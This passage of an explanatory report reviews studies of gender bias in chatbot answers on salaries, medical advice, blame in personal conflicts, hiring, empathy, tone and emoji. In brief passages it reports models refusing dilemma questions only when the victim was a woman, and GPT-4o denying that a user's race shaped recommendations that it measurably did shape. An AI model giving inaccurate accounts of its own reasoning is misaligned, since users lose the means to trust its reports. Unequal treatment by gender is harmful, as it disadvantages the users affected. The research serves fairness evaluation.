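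These results show that gender can change a model's answer when it wouldn't change a doctor's. They don't show that women get worse answers, because the main figures combine swaps from male to female with swaps from female to male. In the first study, altered messages led models to send too many patients home, whereas in the 2026 study most models recommended too much care, and often recommended even more when the wording changed. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending a needless one, so the potential harm depends heavily on which mistake a current chatbot makes.

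All three studies also left out conditions specific to one sex. The 2026 filter, for instance, removed any case that mentioned pregnancy, menopause, endometriosis or breast cancer before the gender swap. This was necessary because swapping the gender in these cases could create confusing ones, such as a man with endometriosis, but it means the swaps didn't cover a large part of women's health care.

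*Gender Differences in the Use of ChatGPT as Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a small study of real users, describes physicians and medical students who used GPT-4 to research cases of work-related lung disease. The answers women received tended to contain more invented statements, although they were as long as the men's and the women had started out knowing more about the subject. The women may have asked different things, so this is only a hint that something in how people write affects accuracy.

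### Letters, résumés and persuasive messages

A chatbot can also disadvantage a woman through what it writes about her. In 2023 Yixin Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, write reference letters for men and women. The letters for men used words such as "expert" and "integrity", while those for women used "beauty" and "delight". An employer comparing the letters would probably favor the candidate described as an expert. These models are now long out of date, but later work found a related problem. When ChatGPT wrote résumés for invented people, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men, according to Stanford (2025). Most users supply their own work history, so the chatbot has less to make up.

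*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a more everyday task. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 requests for persuasive messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and 150 for political arguments. Each request came in two versions that differed only in whether the recipient was male or female. The 13 models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen.

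GPT-4o then compared the two texts in each pair on 19 features, including emotional appeal, logic, warmth, politeness and directness. It scored each feature from −3 to 3, where a positive score means that the text for the woman had more of it. As in the OpenAI study, it rated every pair in both orders. The final score for a pair was:

score = ½ × (first score − second score)

The formula subtracts the second score because it runs in the opposite direction. If GPT-4o gave a pair 2 for warmth in one order and −1 in the other, the pair scored 1.5. The researchers averaged these scores over all requests for each feature, then added the absolute values of the 19 averages to get one total gap per model.

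Every model showed a gap in the same direction. Messages to women were more affectionate, polite and emotional, while those to men were more direct and relied more on logic. When Llama 3.3 wrote messages inviting a sibling to learn a language together, it mentioned careers and challenges to a brother, and love and quality time to a sister. GPT-5 had a significantly larger gap in messages than the older GPT-4.1, which suggests that such differences don't shrink with every new model. GPT-5-mini showed much the same pattern in 15 other languages.

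Three checks support the measurements. Human readers also found the messages to women warmer and those to men more assertive, and a grader from another company gave similar results. Replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones before grading barely changed the results, so those words alone do not explain GPT-4o's grades.

It is less clear who is harmed. The study varied the message's recipient, so it concerns third-person fairness, and Pauli and colleagues did not measure harm or which style persuades better. A warm note about lunch shifts harms nobody. But if a user asks for help pitching a project to a female boss, and the chatbot writes about feelings when it would have used figures for a male boss, the message may insult her and fail to persuade her.

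### Gender-diverse people

Fewer studies support the view that chatbots serve transgender and non-binary people worse, partly because most tests leave these groups out. The salary studies compared only men with women, and Pauli and colleagues compared only male and female recipients.

Hafner and her co-authors are an exception. They found that models treat gender as binary, and they also used 110 illness-related terms to check which illnesses the models associate with different identities. All 16 models tended to link transgender and gender-diverse identities with mental illness and not with physical illness. GPT-2, for example, was more likely to add "post-traumatic stress" after "the person who is genderqueer has" than after the equivalent phrase about a man, and more likely to add "coronavirus" after the phrase about a man.

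GPT-2 dates from 2019, and completing a sentence is different from answering a patient. Part of the association may also exist because a lot of text about transgender people's health discusses mental health. But the association becomes dangerous if a chatbot applies it to someone with chest pain and asks about anxiety first.

Some evidence suggests that models do something like this. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes the largest study so far of how patients' social characteristics affect AI medical advice. The models recommended mental health evaluations more often for some groups, including patients the researchers had labeled LGBTQIA+, even when the case didn't call for one. That label combines sexual orientation with gender identity, so the result doesn't isolate gender-diverse people.

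The first MIT study also found that models more often advised patients to stay home when a message used gender-neutral pronouns. Typos had a similar effect, so the models may have been reacting to any unusual text rather than to the patient's identity. Under either explanation, a non-binary patient who needed a doctor would get the same bad advice.

### Objections to the tests

Critics of this research point out that hardly anyone begins a question about pay with "I am a female". A model may treat such an odd opening as a hint that gender should affect the answer. Sorokovikova and colleagues respond that a chatbot with a memory may already have the user's sex stored from earlier chats. The second experiment by Born and colleagues is stronger evidence against this criticism, because a name and pronouns were enough to produce the gap in all four models.

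The health findings are more likely to be out of date than the findings on salary and persuasive messages. The salary gap and the difference in persuasive messages appear in models from 2025 or later. The large health studies used GPT-4, GPT-4o and open models of about the same age, and developers have worked on medical answers since then. So it's reasonable to be fairly confident about the salary gap, at least for the models tested, but much less sure how a chatbot today would answer a woman with chest pain.

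Both salary studies also sent their questions directly to the models rather than through the public apps. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini add instructions to each chat and may search the web for local pay data, which could narrow or otherwise change the gap. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, however, found that models recommended higher salaries to women, so the direction of the gap may depend on the model and on how the user's gender is indicated.

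The salary gap and OpenAI's finding that names rarely produce harmful stereotypes can both be true, because OpenAI's method judges answers one pair at a time and the gap shows up only in the average of thousands of answers. Suppose ChatGPT told one user to ask for $118,000 and another to ask for $121,000. A grader that saw only those two answers would have no reason to call the difference a stereotype, and it would usually be right, because answers vary that much by chance. OpenAI could check for the bias by averaging the dollar figures in its salary answers separately for women's and men's names.

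## The view that chatbots now favour women over men

The best evidence for this view comes from questions about personal conflicts, where many models blame a man more than a woman for the same conduct. People who hold the view usually attribute the difference to post-training. They argue that developers overcorrected by rewarding models for including women and protecting them from harm while doing much less of this for men. GenderBench (2025), a set of tests run on 12 models, found that women were treated as well as men or better wherever it compared the two directly, and it also calls this overcorrection. The difference in blame is well documented, but the evidence about its cause is much weaker.

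### GAMA-Bench

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested ten models on GAMA-Bench, their collection of 1,298 conflicts in which the user has clearly behaved badly. The models included GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not Claude. In one scenario, the user keeps bees with a partner, spends the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and asks whether that was reasonable.

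To match the pairs, the researchers added gender only at the last step. Language models wrote the scenarios with placeholders for the person at fault and the person affected. Other models removed any scenario that hinted at gender, seemed unrealistic or had the wrong severity. The rest became requests for advice, written as if by the person at fault, and experts removed any that still seemed odd.

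The researchers added gender only after this. In the scenarios about couples, such as controlling a partner's money or invading their privacy, one version begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend, and the other begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend. In the public scenarios, such as taking credit for a coworker's work, only the user's gender changes.

Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers on six measures. It counted punitive words and therapeutic ones, meaning words that comfort the user or put the conduct in context. It also rated how serious the answer made the matter sound, estimated how much of the answer went to empathy and how much to instructions or accusations, and judged whether the answer put all the blame on the user. These are the average differences across the ten models:

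| Measure | Couples | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | 3.3 more for men | 1.2 more for men |
| Therapeutic words | 1.3 more for women | 0.9 more for women |
| Seriousness (1 to 5) | 0.40 higher for men | almost equal |
| Share of answer given to empathy | 9 points more for women | 4 points more for women |
| Share given to instructions or accusations | 14 points more for men | 9 points more for men |
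| All blame on the user | 23 points more for men | 6 points more for men |

In the scenarios about couples, GPT-5.4 put all the blame on the user in 90 percent of the men's versions and 68 percent of the women's. Across models, the gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37 points for Doubao, ByteDance's model. In public conflicts, GPT-5.4's gap was under 3 points.

A model grader could also apply a double standard, because an answer that mentions "your girlfriend" usually reveals the user's gender. When Si and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the grader instead, 97.5 percent of the gaps kept the same direction, but GPT-5.4 could share any bias Gemini has. A check by three people, who compared 200 pairs of answers without seeing the original requests, is more reassuring. Their majority view matched Gemini's 76 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the measure.

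The results only partly fit the defense that the harsher answers are justified because a man who mistreats his girlfriend is, on average, more physically dangerous than a woman who mistreats her boyfriend. The gaps in punitive words and seriousness were largest for minor violence, but the gap in blame was smallest there, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26. Physical danger doesn't seem to justify blaming a man more than a woman for listening to a partner's private recordings.

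### Harshness toward men or protection of women

Popular AI (2026), in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, points out that swapping the user's gender in the scenarios about couples also swaps the partner's. The man may therefore get more blame because he is a man or because the person he wronged is a woman.

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the writer was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions to cover every combination of genders, male or female, for the writer and the other person. Four models, including GPT-5 mini, then judged the writer.

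Both explanations were partly right, but the second person's gender mattered more. Depending on the model, making the writer a woman cut the odds that the writer was blamed by 9 to 52 percent, while making the second person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, a man had refused to move near his partner's university because the degree didn't seem worth the debt. All four models sided with him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

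Those multiples make the effect on verdicts sound larger than it is. They apply to the odds of blame for a single post, which are the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame. For GPT-5 mini, which had the largest multiple, a 1 percent chance of blame would rise to about 8.5 percent, usually leaving the verdict unchanged, while a 50 percent chance would rise to about 90 percent. Most posts were fairly clear-cut, so changing a gender altered only 5 to 19 percent of verdicts, depending on the model. For GPT-5 mini, 3,502 of the changed verdicts favoured women and 1,326 went the other way.

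Changing one romantic partner's gender also turns a gay couple into a straight one or the reverse, so the models may have blamed the man with the boyfriend less partly because the couple was gay. When Sharma and colleagues left out romantic posts, making the second person a woman still multiplied the odds of blame by about 2 to 4 in all four models, and the writer's gender still had a clear effect in three. Protectiveness toward women therefore probably explains a good part of the gap between couples in GAMA-Bench, though some harshness toward men remains.

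A protective verdict in a woman's favour can rest on an old stereotype of women as helpless. On a ten-point scale, the models rated a woman in the second person's role as slightly more vulnerable and slightly less in control of the situation than a man in the same role.

#### Invented dilemmas and real questions

Skeptics can fairly object that GAMA-Bench doesn't resemble what people ask chatbots. One scenario involves a couple who train for bird-imitation contests, and in every scenario the user is plainly in the wrong, which few people asking for advice would admit. This objection applies less to the Reddit posts, because real people wrote the originals about their own lives.

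But Sharma and colleagues kept only posts on which at least 70 percent of readers agreed. People probably ask chatbots about less clear-cut disputes, and gender may matter more when the facts don't settle the question. However, Popular AI describes another controlled test of relationship scenarios in which men were assigned only 0.16 points more fault on a scale from 0 to 7. The direction of the bias is therefore more certain than its size.

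### The Capraro experiments

*Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024) is an early argument that chatbots overcorrect for gender bias. It reports seven experiments on models that OpenAI has since replaced. In three of the experiments, Fulgu and Capraro gave a model short phrases misspelled in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favorite doll or a Superman figure. They asked it to imagine the writer's name, age and gender, ten times for each phrase.

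The researchers scored a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5, and measured how far the answers departed from the stereotype:

index = mean(|stereotypical answer − actual answer|)

GPT-3.5 attributed the phrase about starting hockey to a girl in four of ten runs. On average, it attributed masculine phrases to girls in 53.5% of runs and feminine phrases to boys in 5%. GPT-4o showed a smaller gap, at 25% and 3%. In one phrase, the child had drawn a self-portrait of "a boy", but GPT-3.5 attributed it to a girl in nine of ten runs. When the researchers asked it to explain, it mentioned diversity in five of the nine cases.

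The other experiments asked GPT-4 how acceptable it would be to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It rated harassing a woman 1 all 50 times, while harassing a man averaged 3.34 and sacrificing a person's life 3.61. In a more detailed story about disarming a bomb, violence by a man against a woman averaged 1.75, while violence by a woman against a man averaged 6.40. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 outright to rank such acts, it made no distinction by gender.

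Fulgu and Capraro argued that post-training was the likely cause, largely because of how GPT-4 judged different kinds of violence. It rated abusing a woman far less acceptable than abusing a man (1 against 4.2), but torturing a woman about as acceptable as torturing a man (4.25 against 4.74). If GPT-4 had learned only from its training text that women deserve protection, both gaps should have been large. Abuse, unlike torture, is central to public debate about violence against women, so they inferred that human trainers had taught the model to be especially sensitive to abuse.

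#### Newer models

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) repeated the phrase test and the abuse and torture questions on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, nine of them through their ordinary apps. In the phrase test, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 still attributed boyish phrases to girls more often than girlish phrases to boys, and Claude's result was no longer significant without the phrases that state the child's gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three others showed no clear difference.

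The results were more consistent for the dilemmas, where six of the ten models rated abuse of a man as more acceptable than abuse of a woman. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 also sometimes refused to answer, and every refusal concerned a woman. But Claude Fable 5's gap was only about a quarter of a point, and three models gave the same rating whatever the act or the victim's gender. DeepSeek V4-Flash always strongly agreed, while Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always strongly disagreed.

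GPT-5.5's answers weaken the earlier argument about post-training. It rated abusing a woman 1.04 and a man 6.10, but it also rated torturing a woman 1.22 and a man 5.44, so the bias towards protecting women is no longer limited to the kind of violence that features in gender debates. Across all ten models, the gap was still larger for abuse (2.13 points) than for torture (0.78), which gives the argument some support. Capraro told Dolan (2026), in *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*, that the 2024 results don't necessarily describe today's models.

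### Whether post-training is the cause

Comparing a model before and after post-training is a better way to test the overcorrection explanation. OpenAI's comparison found that reinforcement learning reduced stereotypes triggered by names, but it didn't cover blame in conflicts. GAMA-Bench includes one such comparison, using versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

Before post-training, the model put all the blame on men in 19 percent of the scenarios about couples and on women in 12 percent. In a post-trained version, the figures were 49 and 23 percent. The gap grew from 7.5 points to about 26. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training amplifies the asymmetry.

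Much of that growth comes from the post-trained model blaming everyone more. The model blamed men about 1.6 times as often as women before post-training and 2.1 times as often after, a smaller change than the gap in points suggests. In the public scenarios, the gap in blame grew only from 10 points to 13, and the gap in punitive words shrank. A model without post-training tends to continue a text rather than answer it, so its scores are hard to interpret. The comparison suggests that post-training strengthens an existing bias, but it covers only one small model.

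The bias that was already there could come from people. In *Moral Goodness is Gendered* (2026), a series of studies with 5,376 people, participants pictured a morally good person with a woman's face. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* examined human verdicts on the same Reddit forum that Sharma and colleagues used. It found no overall effect of the writer's gender, but readers judged men more harshly in stories about friendship and relationships. A model could learn that much from ordinary text without its developers encouraging it.

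Hiring tests, which concern third-person fairness, also provide evidence about the cause. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between matched CVs. The models picked the one with a woman's name 56.9 percent of the time, but the gender difference was negligible when they rated CVs one at a time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found that GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal, but developers changed much else between those models. There are exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked men higher in *FAIRE* (2025). GPT-3.5 also does not fit a simple overcorrection explanation, because it favoured men in hiring but gave the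 most boyish phrases to girls.

### Opposite results from the same model

A model can favour women in one task and disadvantage them in another, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. In Bolzoni and Capraro's test, it rated abusing a woman 1.48 and abusing a man 7.00. When Born and colleagues asked the same model what salary a candidate should request, it recommended almost $16,000 less for women. Both results could come from the same stereotype that women need protection and men need to earn.

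Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar split within a single experiment. They gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 résumés that were identical except for the name or pronouns, and asked in separate queries whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what to pay. Women were about 14 percent more likely to get the job and usually got higher ratings, but every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less money on average. Looking at only the hiring answers or only the pay offers would therefore give opposite impressions of which gender the models favoured.

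#### Averages across tasks

Opposite biases can cancel out in an average across tasks, as they can in OpenAI's net stereotype rate. A chatbot that gave women worse answers about pay as often as it gave men worse answers about relationships would show no difference on average.

Averaging across models can also hide differences between them. In the phrase test on ten newer models, the average index was similar for feminine phrases (0.17) and masculine ones (0.13). But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.31 for feminine phrases and 0.01 for masculine ones, while Mistral Small 4 scored 0.16 and 0.39.

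An average bias score can hide a few bad results among many harmless ones. GenderBench scores each test from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most biased, regardless of which gender benefits, so opposite biases can't cancel out. GPT-4o averaged 0.147 over 19 tests, and all 12 models averaged between 0.133 and 0.166. But GPT-4o scored 0.542 on a test of whom it sides with in relationship conflicts and 0.624 on a test of whether the characters it invents have jobs that fit gender stereotypes. Ten of its other scores were below 0.06, which pulled the average down.

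The result therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks. *VIBE* (2026) tested 12 models that accept spoken input and measured how much their answers differed by the speaker's gender or accent. The average difference was about 2 when the models reviewed job candidates and about 14 when they gave advice, so a model that shows little bias on a hiring test could still give men and women quite different advice.

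## The view that a different tone is good service, and what is known about warmth and emoji

One view is that treating people equally doesn't always mean giving them identical answers. On this view, a chatbot should adapt to its user as a good teacher would, and a difference between its answers to a woman and a man is a problem only if it leaves one of them worse off. This is easy to defend when the facts depend on gender or the user has stated a preference, but much harder when the chatbot guesses from a first name what tone someone would like. There is little evidence that such guesses help.

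### Equal treatment without identical answers

People disagree about whether software should adapt at all. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) ran five case studies, changing the names, roles, locations, dialect or style in the text given to writing systems and examining what people expected to happen. Those who wanted the output to change mentioned social norms, cultural differences and accommodating the other person. Those who wanted it to stay the same thought adaptation was unnecessary, doubted that software could do it properly or worried about false assumptions.

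*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument for adaptation. It defines "difference awareness" as a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, so a chatbot that gives men and women the same answer about whether it applies to them misinforms one group. Claude made a similar mistake when it said that the military's fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Of the 37 sets of fairness tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. To pass one of these, a model must be equally willing to date people of any gender.

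Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats both the same. They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + uncalled-for distinctions)

The second score is necessary because a model could do well on the first by distinguishing between groups on every question. If it also picked the right group whenever a distinction was called for, it would score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

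GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 on two older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these newer ones. Telling models to be unbiased mostly lowered their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Telling models to draw more distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so a single instruction probably can't make a model distinguish by gender only when it should.

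Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often tell when a situation calls for a distinction but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether a distinction was called for and then answer the question. This two-step method gave higher difference awareness than any of four one-step methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The result supports their explanation, but a model that scored high on difference awareness may also have drawn distinctions where it shouldn't.

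These studies make a good case against identical answers on questions of fact and some questions of value, such as which groups an employer should try harder to recruit. They don't test tone, and Wang and colleagues don't report results for gender separately from race and religion. The law on the draft is a reason to answer men and women differently, but there is no comparable reason to explain a spreadsheet formula more warmly to Sarah than to Thomas.

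### Requests and guesses

A user can reveal who they are without wanting it to affect the answer. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it affects models' answers anyway. The study looked at race rather than gender, but the same problem arises with both. The researchers sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests for university or neighborhood recommendations. Some requests revealed nothing about the user's race, some included "keep in mind, I am Black", and some only gave a hint, such as volunteering with an organization that mainly serves Black communities.

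The explicit statements changed the recommendations most, as they should, because "keep in mind" is a request. But hints like the volunteering also produced recommendations with more people of the presumed race, even though the volunteer hadn't asked for that and might not have been Black.

The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. When GPT-4o answered no to a Black user, the neighborhoods it had recommended were 15.9 percent Black on average, compared with 12.5 percent when the user had revealed nothing. The difference is modest, but a user who believes the denial has no reason to ask again without hinting at their race.

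Ignoring identity can also disadvantage some users, because a chatbot's default answer may suit others better. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to say more about themselves to get recommendations that suited them equally well. If the default answers to some questions suit men better, women would have to do the same. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should use identity only when the user wants it to, and should always disclose when it does.

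Adapting to a user can serve her badly even when she asks for it. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighborhoods that were home to 7.8 percent of the cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's recommendations covered more than half. A user who asked Llama to consider her race would have seen a very narrow selection without knowing what was missing.

Whether a chatbot should adapt its response to a user's gender often depends on whether the user has asked for that or the chatbot is guessing. A user who writes that she is a woman traveling alone and asks which areas are safe at night has made her gender part of the question. If a user named Emma asks for a train timetable, the chatbot would have to guess that her gender matters to the answer. Eloundou and colleagues consider it reasonable for ChatGPT to use a stored name to address the user or fill in a form,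 and neither requires guessing what women like.

### Empathy toward women and men

Some evidence suggests that models vary their warmth by the user's gender without being asked to. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) gave four models 300 first-person accounts of emotional experiences and changed only the description of the user's age, culture and gender. A program scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed an emotional reaction. In all four models, describing the user as female raised this score more than describing the user as male. For Llama 3 70B, the increases were 0.148 for female users and 0.038 for male users, a gap of about a twentieth of the scale, which few users would notice.

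Llama also used "dude" and "mate" more in answers to men, and "gosh" more in answers to women. Its answers to non-binary and gender-queer users used the word "gender" more often, although these users had sent the same accounts as everyone else. Someone who describes a quarrel with a brother presumably wants a reply about the quarrel. This kind of adaptation could leave gender-diverse users with less help, and it is a more serious problem than a slightly warmer tone.

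A better-known claim about GPT-4o has weaker support. UC Santa Cruz's *AI chatbots perpetuate biases when performing empathy, study finds* reports that the model was overly empathetic when told it was responding to a woman, and closer to a typical human response when told it was responding to a man. But the September 2025 version of the preprint, *Talk, Listen, Connect* by Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr (2024), describes a different test. GPT-4o read people's stories and rated its own empathy from 1 to 5, averaging 3.6 where human readers averaged 3.2. The prompt told GPT-4o to assume the gender of a human reader, and the gender it gave did not describe the storyteller.

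Adding the storyteller's gender slightly lowered the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's, from 0.25 to 0.23. The preprint's main results don't compare female and male storytellers, so the claim in the press release may come from an analysis that this version leaves out. Ratings also don't measure the warmth of replies, so a model could rate two stories equally and still write more warmly to one of the storytellers.

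In *Unveiling Gender Dynamics for Mental Health Posts in Social Media* (2025), Mattson, Weng and Ren gave ChatGPT, Pi and Bard 434 posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as mental illness, suicide and self-harm, and used a machine-learning system to score the empathy in each reply. All three chatbots showed more empathy in replies to women's posts than to men's. Pi, which Inflection designed to be empathetic, showed the most overall but still favored women. According to Fordham, where Ren teaches, posts from people who didn't state a gender also got less empathy than women's, and human replies on Reddit followed the same pattern.

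The women and men had written different posts, so this was not a counterfactual test. If the women described worse distress, or described it more openly, more empathy would be the right response. The human replies don't resolve this, because the people who wrote them may have been reacting to the content or may have had the same bias as the chatbots.

If the gap in warmth remained when only the stated gender changed, a different tone would be hard to defend as good service unless women benefit more from warmth than men do. Assuming warmth helps men too, a man who writes about self-harm and gets a cooler reply because he is a man gets a less helpful one. If warmth doesn't help, there is no reason to give women more of it.

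### Whether women and men benefit from different tones

Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Style* by asking 470 Americans, about half of them women, to find an embassy on a city map. Of these, 158 followed written directions, and the other 312 used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which was friendly to some of them and direct with the rest.

About 76 percent of people who used the friendly version found the embassy, compared with 62 percent of those who used the direct version. Users of the friendly version also rated the conversation 6 points higher on a scale from 19 to 133. But the group that had written directions instead of a chatbot had the highest success rate.

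The effect of the friendly version did not differ significantly between women and men, either for success (p = 0.14) or for satisfaction (p = 0.43). The friendly version nearly tripled women's odds of success and raised men's by only about a third, but the fact that the effect was significant for women and not for men is not enough to conclude that tone matters only to women.

Gender may still make a difference. With fewer than 80 women and 80 men using each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Its results are compatible with the friendly tone helping women much more than men, or helping men slightly more than women. Derner and colleagues warn against rules that automatically give women a friendly chatbot and men a direct one, because such rules could reinforce stereotypes. They recommend letting users choose the style.

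The two chatbots' instructions also differed in more than tone. The researchers told the friendly chatbot to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused and to offer local tips. They told the direct one to be curt and never to suggest a clarification. Some of the 14-point gap in success may therefore come from the extra help, which a direct chatbot could also give.

### Emoji in answers

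No one seems to have published a count of emoji in chatbot answers to women and men. Users may suspect that ChatGPT sends women more of them. This is plausible, since OpenAI found a slightly friendlier tone in answers to users with women's names, but an answer can be friendly without emoji.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Emojis Decoded* (2024), researchers had ChatGPT choose emoji for tweets while acting as a female or a male Twitter user. They did not test how it writes to women or men. The assigned gender changed ChatGPT's choice for 1,110 tweets, but its accuracy was about 21 percent in both roles.

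Gender would be a poor guide for a chatbot's use of emoji, as people's own habits show. *Through a Gender Lens* (2017) analyzed messages from many Android users and found emoji in 7.96 percent of women's messages and 7.02 percent of men's. The gap was wider for regular use: 43.9 percent of women and 29.2 percent of men used emoji in more than 5 percent of their messages.

Suppose these regular users are the only people who want emoji from a chatbot, and equal numbers of women and men use it. Sending emoji to every woman and no man would suit 43.9 percent of the women and 70.8 percent of the men, or about 57 percent of users. Sending no emoji to anyone would suit about 63 percent. Even with a real average difference between the sexes, guessing from gender would do worse than ignoring it. What people type may also not match what they like to receive, which is another reason to ask them what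 they prefer.

#### How readers judge warmth and emoji

*The Dark Side of a Smiley*, published in 2018 by Ella Glikson, Arik Cheshin and Gerben van Kleef, reported three experiments on first impressions from work messages. Smileys made the sender seem less competent and no warmer. The harm depended on how formal the setting was. These were messages between people, so the result applies most directly to text that a chatbot drafts for someone to send.

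Readers seem to mind warmth less in a chatbot's own answers. In the embassy study, users of the friendly version and users of the direct version gave their chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness. This suggests warmth did little harm to the chatbot's credibility, though the study didn't measure competence directly or test emoji separately. Derner and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an informal style made chatbots seem more sociable but sometimes out of place in goal-directed tasks.

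#### A restaurant tip and a letter to an employer

Two hypothetical users, Nina and Mark, each ask a chatbot for a good place to eat noodles. Both answers recommend the same restaurant and advise booking ahead on Fridays, but Nina's is chattier and includes two emoji. Nina is the only person who reads her answer, it gives her the same information as Mark's, and she can ask the chatbot to stop using emoji if they annoy her. It's hard to see any harm in a single answer like this, even if the chatbot guessed her taste from her name.

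Now imagine that Nina and Mark both ask for a letter requesting a promotion, and neither mentions tone. Nina's draft has the same two emoji and a warmer tone than Mark's. This time the reader is her manager, who didn't choose the style and may judge her competence by it. Mark's plainer draft gives him a better chance of promotion.

The warmth could do more damage if it replaced content. Suppose Mark's draft says that he trained four new colleagues and cut the team's costs, while Nina's draft, written from the same notes, says how much she loves the team. She will probably spot the emoji and delete them. She is less likely to notice that an achievement is missing, especially if she relied on the chatbot to pick her best ones. Similarly, if the chatty version of the restaurant tip leaves out the advice to book, Nina may turn up on a Friday and find no table.

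#### A test that would count them

Emoji are easier to measure than stereotypes because a simple program can count them without a model grader. Researchers could run the counterfactual test on several thousand ordinary requests, adding a version with no name and one in which the user says they are non-binary. The users' messages should contain no emoji, since emoji can also suggest gender. Running the test in the public apps would be best because their built-in instructions may affect style.

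The number of answers needed depends on how big a gap the researchers want to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5 percent threshold, the approximate number per gender is:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of answers to women and men that contain an emoji. If the shares were 22 and 20 percent (invented figures), the test would need about 6,500 answers for each gender, far fewer than the 100,000 pairs in OpenAI's study.

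The researchers should total the results separately for answers meant for the user and drafts meant for someone else, because an emoji matters more in a letter to an employer than in a restaurant recommendation. For each pair, they should also list the facts and recommendations in both answers and check whether the friendlier one has fewer. If women got the same content with more emoji, and only in answers they alone would read, the difference would be a matter of taste that a setting could fix.

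## Whether tests based on names miss what wording, emoji and voice reveal

OpenAI's tests found that a user's name rarely leads to a harmful stereotype, but a chatbot can also infer gender from wording, emoji and voice. Researchers who find more bias often argue that name tests miss these cues. Such cues can change a model's output when names don't, but most of the changes these researchers have measured are small, and many come from small or outdated models. It is also hard to show that a model reacting to how someone writes is reacting to their gender.

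### Requests written in a woman's or a man's style

Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chats: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each as a women's version and a men's version. The women's version had more hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives ("lovely") and words like "we" and "our". The men's version was direct and used "I" more than "we". In one pair, about a cover letter for a sailing instructor, the men's version was a direct order for the letter, while the women's version was a suggestion that "we" might "sort of polish" it together.

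Four models answered both versions: GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a very small Llama 3 model. The researchers measured the length of the answers, the length and variety of the words, and how hard the text was to read. One of their measures, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

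They also scored formality, which rises with the share of nouns and similar words and falls with the share of verbs and similar words.

The women's version mostly got plainer answers, with shorter words and easier sentences. GPT-4's answers to it were also less formal, scoring 60.2 against 63.1 for emails and 66.0 against 67.7 for job applications. For resignation letters, the paper reports the difference in formality as significant in the text but not significant in an appendix.

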